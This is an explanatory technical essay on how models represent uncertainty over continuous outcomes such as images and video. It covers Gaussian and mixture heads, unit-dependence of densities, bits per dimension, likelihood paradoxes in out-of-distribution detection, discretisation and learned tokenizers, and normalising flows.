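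A Gaussian for an image has to cover 12,288 numbers at once. The simplest version has a separate standard deviation for each number and treats their errors as independent. Its samples look like the average frame with static on top, because nothing makes neighbouring pixels change together. The full version also has a covariance for every pair of numbers, which measures how they vary together. With the variances included, the network would have to produce 12,288 × 12,289 / 2, or about 75.5 million, distinct entries for every frame. For a high-definition frame, the number is about 19 trillion. Some compromises use far fewer numbers by describing only the most important joint variations.

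Even a perfect covariance table can't represent "either left or right". Suppose the left ball has a brightness of 1 or 0, and the right ball has the other value. A Gaussian with the correct means and covariances gives them brightnesses of (1 + t)/2 and (1 − t)/2, where t comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These always add up to 1, so the model captures the link between the balls. But the most likely value of t is 0, which again gives two half-transparent balls. If t is 2, the brightnesses are 1.5 and −0.5, and an image can't have negative brightness.

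### Mixture heads

A mixture head outputs several bell curves and a weight for each:

p(y) = w₁ N(y; μ₁, σ₁) + … + w_K N(y; μ_K, σ_K)

Here N(y; μ, σ) is the height of a bell curve at y, and the weights add up to one. The network usually computes the weights with a softmax over the K components instead of over a list of outcomes. Two narrow curves at −1 and +1, each with a weight of 50%, describe the ball almost perfectly. With enough components, a mixture can approximate practically any density over a single number.

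*Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks* counts mixtures of Gaussians among the classical latent-variable models, in which an unobserved variable explains the part of the outcome that the input doesn't. In a mixture, this variable is the Gaussian that the outcome came from. The classical training method alternates between estimating which Gaussian each outcome came from and adjusting the Gaussians.

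A mixture over whole frames would need too many components to be practical. If a scene contains 20 balls that each go left or right independently, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. The mixture needs a component for each, and with 12,288 means per component the network would output almost 13 billion numbers. With three directions per ball, there would be about 3.5 billion components.

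Using a separate mixture for every pixel takes much less computation but does not capture how pixels depend on each other. For example, a ball one pixel wide might be equally likely to appear on the left or on the right. Each of the two pixels correctly shows the ball half the time, but if the model samples them independently, a quarter of the frames contain two balls and another quarter contain none.

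The chain rule solves this problem too. If the model predicts one number at a time and each prediction can depend on the earlier ones, the prediction for the right pixel can take into account whether the left one already shows the ball. Twenty balls then need 20 mixtures of two components each instead of one mixture with a million. This is the closest continuous equivalent of a language model, but it brings back the long sequence of steps.

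A mixture's log loss also has no lower limit. Suppose a mixture is fitted to 100 recorded places where a ball stopped, and one component with a weight of 1% is centred exactly on one of them. If that component is a millimetre wide, it contributes a density of about 4 per metre at that point. If it is a micrometre wide, it contributes about 4,000. The other components still cover the other 99 places, so the average log loss keeps falling as this one gets narrower, although the model has learned nothing about where the next ball will stop. A softmax doesn't have this problem, because a token's probability can't exceed one and so its log loss can't fall below zero.

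## Why are probability densities hard to compare?

The density from a Gaussian or mixture head describes uncertainty completely, but its values depend on the units and encoding of the outcome. Suppose a model forecasts where a ball will stop with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 5 cm. Here is the same forecast in two units:

| | In metres | In centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Peak density | 8.0 per metre | 0.080 per centimetre |
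| Differential entropy | −2.3 bits | +4.4 bits |
| Log loss if the ball stops at the centre | −3.0 bits | +3.6 bits |
| Probability of stopping within 5 cm of the centre | 68% | 68% |

Differential entropy is the continuous version of entropy, with a density instead of probabilities and an integral instead of a sum:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

The differential entropy of a bell curve with standard deviation σ is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits, so its value depends on the unit of measurement. If distances are measured in metres, the entropy is zero when the standard deviation is about 24 cm. If they are measured in centimetres, it is zero when the standard deviation is about 2.4 mm. Zero entropy therefore doesn't mean certainty for a continuous quantity, as it does for a token. A certain prediction would have a differential entropy of minus infinity.

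### Changing the variable

Let z = f(x) be another way of writing the same outcome, where f is smooth and invertible. The density of z is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

The derivative measures how much f stretches the number line around x. Stretching spreads the same probability over a longer interval, so the density falls. Converting metres to centimetres stretches every interval by a factor of 100 and divides every density by 100. For vectors, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) replaces f′ and measures the change in volume.

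Colour encodings can change the relative densities of two pixel values because they stretch the brightness scale unevenly. Many image files store roughly the square root of the light intensity. If the intensity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. The density of the stored value v is then 2v, which is 0.2 for a dark pixel at v = 0.1 and 1.8 for a bright one at v = 0.9. The bright pixel's stored value therefore has nine times the density of the dark one's, even though their light intensities have the same density.

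Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that, under mild conditions, the data can be re-encoded in a continuous, invertible way that gives every point any desired density. One such re-encoding makes all densities equal. Therefore, even with a perfect model of the data, we can't tell which of two images is more unusual from their densities alone.

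Applying an invertible function f to a variable x changes its differential entropy by the average of log₂|f′(x)|, or, for vectors, the average log₂ of the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant. Entropies from different latent spaces therefore can't be compared, because the scale of a latent vector is arbitrary. If one network produces latent vectors with 1,000 entries, and another produces the same vectors with every entry doubled, the second network's vectors have a differential entropy 1,000 bits higher, although they are no more uncertain.

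### What stays the same

The probability of a region stays the same when the scale changes, as long as we convert the region's borders too. In the example with light, an intensity below 0.25 and a stored value below 0.5 are the same event, which has a 25% probability on either scale. But someone has to choose the regions, whereas a language model's vocabulary already defines its possible outcomes.

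The ratio of two models' densities at the same point also stays the same when the outcome is re-encoded, because both densities contain the same stretching factor. Suppose a second model forecasts the ball with the same centre but a standard deviation of 10 cm. At the centre, the first model's density is twice the second's in any unit. Averaging the logarithm of the density ratio over the first forecast gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0.46 bits in metres, centimetres or any other invertible encoding.

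For the same reason, the difference between two models' average log losses on the same data is meaningful. We can say that model A predicts these frames 200 bits better than model B, as long as both densities are defined over the same space.

### Unbounded likelihood on stored pixels

A continuous density also causes problems when the data are discrete. A stored pixel value is always a whole number from 0 to 255, so a model can put a narrow spike of density on each one. If every spike has a weight of 1/256 and a width of a millionth of a level, the log loss is −11.9 bits, even though the model treats all 256 values as equally likely. The loss falls without limit as the spikes get narrower, as it does when a mixture component shrinks onto a training example.

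Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that the likelihood can be arbitrarily high even on test images, because their pixel values are the same whole numbers that appear in the training images.

The usual repair is dequantisation, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every stored value. A pixel with the value 87 then lies anywhere between 87 and 88, and a narrow spike at 87 almost always misses it. To see why this works in general, let q be the model's density and Q(x) the probability it gives to the whole box of noisy versions of a stored image x:

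Q(x) = ∫ q(x + u) du

Here u is the noise, and the integral runs over the box. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of log q(x + u) over the noise is at most log Q(x). The continuous model's log loss on noisy data is therefore at least as high as the log loss of Q, which cannot be negative because Q assigns ordinary probabilities to stored images.

The two losses are equal only if the density is flat within each box. If the density in a one-dimensional box is 1.5 times the average in one half and 0.5 times the average in the other, the measured loss is 0.21 bits too high. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that this gap puts continuous models at a disadvantage against models that predict the 256 levels directly. *Flow++* (2019) reduces the gap by learning the shape of the noise instead of using uniform noise.

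*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that dequantisation is still standard practice and describes a further mismatch. Researchers train diffusion models on images with bell-shaped noise around each stored value but evaluate them on images with uniform noise.

### Bits per dimension

Papers on image models usually report bits per dimension, which is the log loss of an image divided by the number of values in it. For a discrete model, this is the average number of bits that an ideal lossless code based on the model needs for one colour value. For a continuous model with dequantisation, it is an upper bound on that number. A model that gives all 256 levels the same probability scores 8. At 3.4 bits per dimension, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes about 5.2 kilobytes instead of 12.3.

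The density of a pixel value also depends on its unit. Many programs rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, which multiplies the density of each value by 256. *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025) gives the necessary correction of 8 bits per value. Without it, a score of 3.4 would appear as −4.6.

The correction is an instance of a general link between the two kinds of entropy. If one sorts a continuous quantity into bins of width Δ, narrow enough that the density barely changes within a bin, the entropy of the bin number is

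H ≈ h(X) − log₂ Δ

For the ball, centimetre bins give 4.4 bits and millimetre bins give 7.7. The unit used for h doesn't matter, as long as the bin width Δ is in the same unit. Finer bins always add bits, so a continuous outcome has no total number of bits until someone chooses a bin width.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) apply this to 64 by 64 pixel greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. With brightness between 0 and 1, they estimate a differential entropy equivalent to about −3.8 bits per pixel. Dividing brightness into bins of width 1/256 adds 8 bits, giving 4.2 bits per pixel. This corresponds to about 10^5,180 typical photographs among the 10^9,860 possible images.

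Scores in bits per dimension are comparable only for the same images at the same resolution. Copying every pixel of an image into a block of four quadruples the number of values but adds no information, so an ideal model's score falls to a quarter. Comparisons are rough even on a single dataset. Guth and colleagues list scores from 2.99 to 3.81 for eight models on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, but they warn that a score can shift by half a bit or more depending on how researchers shrink or augment the images, how they convert densities to probabilities, and whether they report an exact value, a bound or an estimate. A difference of 0.1 bits between two papers may therefore not show that one model is better.

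### Good likelihood with bad samples

Theis and colleagues also showed that a model can have a good log loss and still produce bad samples. For example, a model could draw 1% of its samples from a good image model and the other 99% from random static. Its density for any image is at least 1% of the good model's, so its log loss is at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits higher. Spread over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, this is 0.002 bits per dimension, too small a difference to notice in a table of results.

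Good samples don't guarantee a good log loss either. A model that stores its training images and adds invisible noise produces convincing pictures, but it assigns almost no density to a new photograph.

Some researchers estimated a model's likelihood by placing a small bell curve around each of its samples and scoring test images under the resulting mixture, with higher scores being better. On handwritten digits, using real training images as the samples gave a score of 243. A crude model that could only repeat 10,000 cluster centres scored 313, even though its true log-likelihood was minus infinity. The true distribution doesn't get the best score, so the method is an improper scoring rule.

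Mixing a good model with static does less harm when the mixture is used for prediction. If the mixture has to complete an image from its visible half, that half is far more probable under the good model than under static, so nearly all the weight goes to the good model. The argument also applies to discrete probabilities, since a language model mixed with 99% gibberish would lose at most 6.6 bits on a whole book.

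### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

One might at least expect a model to give unfamiliar images a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a model that computes exact densities. They trained it on one set of images and tested it on another:

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
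|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | FashionMNIST | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.83 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles gave a lower log loss to house numbers, which it had never seen, than to CIFAR-10 images. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had about 10^994 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Images of a single colour had an even lower loss, at 0.59 bits per dimension. Averaging five models did not fix the problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a lower loss than house numbers.

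The way densities depend on encoding can't fully explain this pattern. Nalisnick and colleagues also found it with PixelCNN, which predicts each colour value with a softmax over 256 levels and so gives probabilities rather than densities.

Their own explanation is that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with about the same average pixel values but less variation. A formula that Kim and Yoon (2026) use in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* makes this precise. For familiar data P, unfamiliar data Q and a model p,

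loss on Q − loss on P = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and H is the (differential) entropy. Suppose a ball's stopping points have a standard deviation of 10 cm and the model knows this exactly. Now someone substitutes another ball, whose stopping points have the same centre but a standard deviation of 5 cm. The entropy is 1 bit lower, and the model pays only 0.46 bits for being wrong about the spread. Its log loss is therefore 0.54 bits lower on the unfamiliar ball, although it is a perfect model of the familiar one.

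### Typical sets

The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a higher density than it gives its training images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can happen with a high-dimensional Gaussian.

If 3,072 independent numbers are each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their joint density is highest where all of them are zero. If the numbers represent an image, that point could be a plain grey one. The squared distance from it is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so a typical sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 away, and almost all samples are between 53 and 58 away. The density at the centre is e^1,536, or about 10^667, times higher than at the typical distance. But the region around the centre has so little volume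 that practically all samples fall outside it and look like static.

Coin tosses behave the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But you would usually see about 600 heads, because a vast number of sequences have about 600 heads and only one has 1,000.

The typical set consists of the outcomes whose log loss is close to the entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging a batch of images if its average log loss is too far above or below the training images' average. This worked in several of the cases where likelihood alone had failed, but the results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models.

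An outcome can also have a typical density without being a typical sample. In the Gaussian example, a vector with one entry of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros is a typical distance from the centre, but no real sample looks like that. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) makes the general point that checking a vector's length is not enough.

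The thin-shell picture doesn't hold for photographs. Guth and colleagues computed the densities of 50,000 ImageNet test images and found that the highest was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. For 50,000 samples from a Gaussian of the same dimension, that ratio would be only about 10^165. Small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities and dense textures the lowest. Textured images still occur in the dataset, despite their low individual densities, because vastly more of them are possible. A typicality test for single photographs would therefore have to accept a huge range of densities.

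### What recent work concludes

Newer models have not removed the problem. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood. The likelihood also had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by the size of its PNG file. (The sample included heavily blurred images, which probably made the correlation stronger.)

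Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not content, mainly determines which images get the higher likelihood. In one experiment, adding faint noise to the house numbers let Glow separate them almost perfectly from CIFAR-10. Their method uses a separate network to judge how closely an image resembles the training data, then adds more noise to images that resemble it less. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the model only the noise. The information about content evidently came from the separate network, and the likelihood reflected only the amount of noise.

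In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue from their experiments that likelihood is not inherently flawed. Their diffusion model also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images when it worked with pixels, but not when it worked with the internal representations of an image classifier. They then tested several image encoders with ImageNet as the familiar data, measuring how often a random familiar image gets a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one, where chance is 50%. The average over four unfamiliar datasets was 93% with an encoder called DINOv2 but only 64% with another called MAE. This large difference, however, fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that what a density reveals depends on the choice of representation. With DINOv2, measuring the distance to the nearest training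 images also reached 93%, without any density.

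## What is gained and lost by turning continuous data into tokens?

Discretisation replaces a continuous quantity with a finite set of bins or codes. A model can then use a softmax, as language models do, and output probabilities, which don't depend on units and never exceed one. But these probabilities apply to the bins or codes, so how informative they are about the original quantity depends on how the bins were chosen or the codes were trained.

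### Fixed bins

The simplest method divides a number's range into intervals and treats each interval as a token. The file format has already done this for stored images. PixelRNN, the model in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016), predicts such images one colour value at a time with a 256-way softmax. If it assigns a probability of 10% to the value 87, it predicts a 10% chance that the file contains 87 at that point.

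The researchers also tried a mixture of continuous densities in the same network. On CIFAR-10, the softmax reached 3.06 bits per dimension and the mixture 3.22 (lower is better), a difference of about 490 bits per image. To make the scores comparable, they spread each level's probability evenly over an interval of width one, which turns the softmax into a density made of flat steps. The softmax could produce several peaks or a long tail without a formula prescribing those shapes. It often gave extra probability to the levels 0 and 255, which are common in photographs, and it never gave any to values outside the range, whereas continuous densities typically do.

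For a continuous quantity such as a temperature or an energy, someone has to choose the bins. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) describes the usual set-up. A network outputs a softmax over the bins, which turns regression, the prediction of a number, into classification. Dividing each bin's probability by its width then gives a density. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) compares ways of training networks on tables of data and considers losses of this kind a promising option, with 4 to 256 bins.

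Robot controllers also turn continuous values into tokens. *RT-2* (2023) divides each continuous dimension of a robot's movement into 256 equal bins, so a movement becomes a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" (example from *Open X-Embodiment*, 2023). *OpenVLA* (2024) spaces its bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements, so that a few extreme movements don't widen every bin. It then replaces the 256 least used tokens in a language model's vocabulary with these bins. The token probabilities estimate how likely a movement is to appear in the training demonstrations, not how likely it is to succeed.

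With bins, the probabilities add up to one, and the calibration checks used for text also work for numbers. Bins have an advantage over words because neighbouring bins combine into a meaningful interval. For example, the probability that a ball stops in the left half of a track is the sum of the probabilities of the bins in that half.

### Ten bins or a hundred

Suppose a ball on a two-metre track stops about 50 cm to the left of the centre half the time and about 50 cm to the right the other half. Around each of these places, the stopping points form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A forecaster who doesn't know this divides the track into equal bins and estimates their probabilities from 100 throws:

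| | Ten bins | A hundred bins |
|---|---|---|
| Bin width | 20 cm | 2 cm |
| True probability of a bin at a peak | 48% | 7.8% |
| Density in that bin (true peak: 4.0 per metre) | 2.4 per metre | 3.9 per metre |
| Extra log loss from the bin width alone | 0.27 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Expected throws in that bin | 48 | 8 |
| Typical relative error of the estimate | 10% | 34% |

The ten-bin and hundred-bin versions both show two peaks with nothing between them, which a single Gaussian can't do. Ten bins blur the shape of each peak, while a hundred leave too few throws in each bin. The stretch from 10 to 12 cm beyond a peak has a true probability of 0.7%, but there is a 48% chance that none of the 100 throws lands there. Raw counts would then give that stretch zero probability, and the log loss would be infinite if a ball later stopped there.

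The result with ten bins also depends on where the boundaries lie. If the peaks were 40 cm from the centre instead of 50, each would sit on a boundary and spread over two bins. The extra log loss would rise from 0.27 to 0.95 bits, although the ball would be no harder to predict. Narrow bins work better with more data. With 10,000 throws, the typical error for a 2 cm bin at a peak falls to about 3%.

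### The order of the bins

A plain softmax treats bins as unrelated categories. Suppose the ball stops in bin 75, and two models both gave that bin 10%. The first put the remaining 90% in bin 76, and the second put it in bin 20. Both models get the same log loss. *Distribution Learning for Molecular Regression* (2024) illustrates this weakness with histograms.

This means a model needs more data, but it doesn't make log loss misleading on average. If the ball often stops in bin 76 as well, the first model does better over many throws. The true distribution still has the lowest expected loss. PixelRNN received no information that levels 51 and 52 are neighbours, but it still learned sensible distributions from millions of colour values. With little data, a model is more likely to need that information.

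One remedy is to train on a small bell curve around the true value instead of a single correct bin, as *From Regression to Classification* (2025) does for the energies of molecules. A ball that stops in bin 75 then also raises the probabilities of bins 74 and 76. However, the best prediction under this loss is the true distribution blurred by the bell curve. If the stopping points and the bell curve each have a standard deviation of 5 cm, the model learns a standard deviation of 7.1 cm and is underconfident.

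*Distribution Learning for Molecular Regression* instead adds a penalty for the distance between the histogram's mean and the true value. The penalty can improve point predictions, but the combined loss is no longer proper. If the ball goes right 60% of the time and both terms have equal weight (using metres and natural logarithms), the loss is lowest when the model assigns a 65% probability to the right.

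A third approach changes only the token vectors that training starts from. Earlier robot models assigned bins to arbitrary text tokens, whose learned vectors are unrelated. *MolmoAct* (2025) assigns neighbouring bins to neighbouring symbols with similar vectors, so the network doesn't have to learn the order from scratch. This doesn't change the loss, so the best possible probabilities stay the same.

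### Learned codebooks

Separate bins for every number in an image lead to very long sequences. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced a model that learns tokens for larger pieces of an image, the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). It works in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns the image into a grid of vectors. In one experiment, a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels became a grid of 32 by 32.
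2. The model replaces each vector with the nearest one in a learned codebook, which had 512 entries, and keeps only the number of that entry.
3. A decoder network looks up the entries and rebuilds the image from them.

If a codebook contained only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), an encoder output of (0.8, 0.3) would become (1, 0), the nearest entry, at a squared distance of 0.13. An output of (0.9, 0.1) would also become (1, 0), so the decoder would receive the same input for both.

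The encoder and decoder learn to make the rebuilt image resemble the original. Choosing the nearest codebook entry gives no useful gradient for training, since a small change in the encoder's vector usually leaves the chosen entry the same. The method therefore passes the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder, skipping this choice. Two more terms in the loss pull the codebook entries and the encoder's outputs towards each other. After this training, a separate model learns to predict the codes one after another with a softmax, like a language model with a vocabulary of 512 words.

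The photograph is stored as 1,024 codes of 9 bits each, which take up about 1/43 of the space of the original file format. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

A probability of 30% for code 137 means a 30% chance that the encoder would choose code 137 there. Nobody defined in advance what kinds of image content that covers. To get the likelihood of the actual image, one also has to include the decoder's density for the pixels:

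log p(image) ≥ log p(codes) + log p(image | codes)

This is only a lower bound because other codes could have produced the same image. In many models, the second term is again a density, so it has the same problems with units and spikes.

### When small changes alter the codes

If an encoder's output lies close to the boundary between two codebook entries, a tiny change in the image can switch the code. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) tested this with a tokenizer that turns each image into 128 tokens, searching for changes of at most 2 or 4 levels out of 255 per colour value that would disrupt the encoding. Most of the tokens changed, even when the attack failed to mislead the model that used them. Ordinary camera noise may do much less, because these changes were chosen deliberately. Tokenizers trained to resist such attacks stayed stable.

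An image tokenizer can have several codes that mean nearly the same thing, and a model may split probability between them, as it does between "sofa" and "couch". Suppose someone replaced every entry in the codebook with two nearly identical ones, and a random, imperceptible detail in the image determined which was used. The entropy of each code would rise by one bit, and the entropy of a 32 by 32 grid of codes would rise by 1,024 bits, although the visible content would be as predictable as before. Entropies and log losses from different image tokenizers are therefore not comparable, and images have no simple equivalent of grouping text answers by meaning.

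### How much detail is lost

Encoding data with a codebook discards any detail the chosen entries don't capture. *ViewMask-1-to-3* (2025) lists tokenizers that shrink images by a factor of 16 in each direction. One with 8,192 codes reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 17.8 decibels, compared with 22.9 for a continuous tokenizer, so its squared error was about 3.3 times as large. *Phaedra* (2026) shows similar loss in physical science data, where a continuous range of values collapses into a few distinct ones.

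*The Compression Gap* (2026) argues that turning continuous movements into tokens can limit robots. Its token-based controller has 1,000 codes, so each token can carry at most about 10 bits of information about the next movement, however well the robot sees.

A code with a larger squared error hasn't necessarily lost more of the meaning. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a sequence of eight codebooks, each encoding what the previous ones missed. It then kept only four, leaving out the first, which holds the coarse features. The error was nine times that of a single ordinary codebook, but a language model that read the codes averaged 60.7 on eight tests of image understanding, against 51.2 with the single codebook. The four codebooks supplied 56 bits per image patch, and the single one supplied 14. With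 16 codebooks and a new way of dividing up the information, discrete tokens matched continuous features.

More detail often requires a longer sequence of tokens. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of video generation, notes that high-quality video can require so many tokens that generation becomes slow and errors accumulate. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a tokenizer for robot movements that first transforms them so that their components are less correlated, then merges frequent combinations into single tokens.

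### Numbers written as digits

Language models can also predict numbers by writing them out in digits, which requires no new tokens. For a two-digit number, the first digit selects one of ten wide bins, and the second selects one of ten narrow bins inside it. Scoring a number this way takes 20 probabilities, ten for each digit, instead of the 100 needed if every narrow bin had its own token.

Suppose a model forecasts a temperature by generating, in order, "2" with probability 0.8, "0" with 0.5, the decimal point with 0.9, "3" with 0.2, and the end of the number with 0.9. By the chain rule, the text "20.3" has a probability of 6.5%. If everyone rounds to tenths, this is the probability of a temperature between 20.25 and 20.35. But the model's probabilities refer to what the text will say, and "20.30" is a different text for the same temperature, while people may write "20" more often than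 thermometer readings would justify.

The first digit alone gives little information about a number's size, because a number that starts with "2" could be 2, 20 or 20,000. Numbers that are close in value can also differ in every digit, as 19.9 and 20.0 do. To find the probability of a temperature above 20.5, one has to add up the probabilities of many strings or, more commonly, sample many numbers and count how many are above 20.5.

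In March 2026, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* that one can often skip the sampling. They had Llama-2-7B, which writes each digit as a separate token, continue series of numbers. For each series, they recorded the network's internal vectors before it wrote the first digit, and sampled 100 continuations. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the properties of those samples from the vectors. One part of each probe predicted the number's order of magnitude, and the other predicted its value on that scale.

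The probes predicted the right order of magnitude over 90% of the time. Other probes predicted intervals using quantiles, the values below which a given share of the samples falls. On artificial data, the 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. The probe's forecasts of the true next value were about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

The intervals became less reliable on unfamiliar data:

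| Training data of the probe | Share of samples within its 90% intervals, real-world series |
|---|---|
| Series from the same collections | 88.5% |
| Series from other real-world collections | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

These percentages measure how well the probe describes the language model, not whether the model's predictions are accurate. If Llama's samples were far too close together, a good probe would reproduce that overconfidence. The method also requires access to the network's internals and a new probe for each model. Still, the model evidently represents a spread of possible numbers before it generates a digit. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a similar spread to decide which questions need long reasoning, which reduces the number of generated tokens by 30–47% without losing accuracy.

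### Does tokenising the world work?

In a conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that many people had instinctively decided "let's just tokenize the world", cutting video frames into squares and feeding these to a huge model as if they were words. He said this approach "doesn't work that well".

For image quality, recent results contradict this. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared token-based and continuous generators on ImageNet by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the features of generated images, taken together, differ from those of real ones. Lower is better. The paper's best token-based model scored 0.99, and the best continuous model in the comparison scored 1.13. Both used guidance, which strengthens the influence of the requested category and, like a temperature other than 1, changes the distribution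 of the samples. Without guidance, the scores were 1.42 and 1.51.

Yu and colleagues attribute the earlier lead of continuous models mainly to the number of bits. Their tokenizer had a lower reconstruction FID than a widely used continuous one (0.50 against 0.62) with a quarter of the bits. But it needed 64 bits per token, or about 18 billion billion possible codes, far too many for a softmax. They therefore tested three ways to predict the codes:

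| Bits per token | FID of reconstructions | Generated: softmax over all codes | Generated: all bits at once | Generated: a few bits at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.80 | 10.77 | 3.10 |
| 16 | 1.02 | 2.90 | 23.11 | 1.68 |
| 18 | 0.93 | 3.45 | 21.81 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 0.70 | out of memory | 45.11 | 2.37 |
| 64 | 0.50 | out of memory | 73.67 | 2.60 |

More bits always improved the reconstructions, but the generated images were best at 16 bits. As with the choice between ten bins and a hundred, finer codes preserve more detail but are harder to predict.

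Predicting all bits at once fails for the same reason that sampling every pixel independently can produce a frame with two balls or none. Choosing a few bits at a time lets later bits depend on earlier ones, but the probability of a code can then depend on the order in which the model fills in the bits. *BitDance* (2026) uses diffusion to generate codes with up to 2^256 possible values. It reaches an FID of 1.24, but it has no softmax that gives the probability of a code. Some of the best token-based generators therefore lack some of the advantages that tokens offer for expressing uncertainty.

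Token-based and continuous models produce videos of similar quality. The token-based model *InfinityStar* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) scored 83.74 on VBench, a test of video quality and agreement with the prompt. Among continuous models, HunyuanVideo scored 83.24, Wan 2.1 scored 84.70 and Goku scored 84.85. InfinityStar generated a five-second clip in 58 seconds, while Wan 2.1 took 1,864. The scores aren't strictly comparable because a program rewrote InfinityStar's prompts, but human raters also preferred its videos to HunyuanVideo's. Its fine detail was weak in fast scenes, and errors built up over long interactive videos. Most leading generators are still continuous, but poor picture quality from tokens is unlikely to be the reason.

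LeCun's reason was that the details of a video are unpredictable. These scores don't test whether a model represents that uncertainty correctly. A video generator that always sent the ball left could do well on VBench, as long as each clip looked good and matched the prompt. Testing whether it has learned that the ball goes right half the time would require generating many continuations of the same clip and comparing how often the ball goes each way with how often it does in reality.

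## Which models give distributions over continuous outcomes without tokens?

Normalising flows, variational autoencoders and diffusion models represent distributions over images or video without a list of outcomes. They learn to turn random noise into images or video, and the noise has a simple distribution, usually an independent bell curve for each number. That distribution already has a total probability of one, so these models avoid the integral over all possible frames that energy-based models need.

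In its 2021 essay, Meta AI doubted that "suitable" distributions over video frames would ever exist. It called the variational autoencoder, one of these model families, a successful example of a model with an unobserved input, but objected that it had not yet produced good representations for other visual tasks. Taken literally, the doubt was wrong even then, because normalising flows were already computing exact densities for images. Whether a distribution is suitable depends on what one can do with it, and the families differ a lot in what their distributions allow.

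### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns an outcome x into noise z = f(x). Running it backwards turns noise into outcomes. The change-of-variables rule gives the density:

p(x) = p₀(f(x)) × |det J(x)|

Here p₀ is the density of the noise, and the determinant of the Jacobian J again measures the stretching.

The ball, for example, stops about 50 cm to the left or right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 5 cm on each side. A suitable f maps the left-hand stopping points to negative noise values and the right-hand ones to positive values. At the right-hand peak, f(x) is 0.67, and the noise density at that value is 0.318. The slope of f there is 12.6 per metre, so the ball's density is 0.318 × 12.6 = 4.0 per metre. Between the two peaks, f is almost flat, so the density is almost zero.

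Training minimises the log loss, which is, up to a constant,

½‖f(x)‖² − ln |det J(x)|

*Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the two terms. The first pulls all data towards zero, where the noise is densest, and the second stops the network from squeezing everything into that point.

For an image of 12,288 numbers, computing the determinant of an arbitrary Jacobian would take roughly a trillion operations. Zhai and colleagues' model, TarFlow, avoids this by processing an image patch by patch. A transformer uses the earlier patches to predict a shift μ and a scale σ for every number x in the next patch, and the flow computes z = (x − μ)/σ. Since each patch's μ and σ depend only on earlier patches, the determinant is the product of all the 1/σ. If μ is 0.5, σ is 0.05 and x is 0.6, then z is 2, and x contributes a density of 0.054/0.05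 = 1.08.

One such block is a Gaussian head combined with the chain rule. TarFlow stacks several blocks that run through the image in alternating directions, and the resulting distribution can have many peaks. *STARFlow* (2025) proves that three or more blocks can approximate any continuous density.

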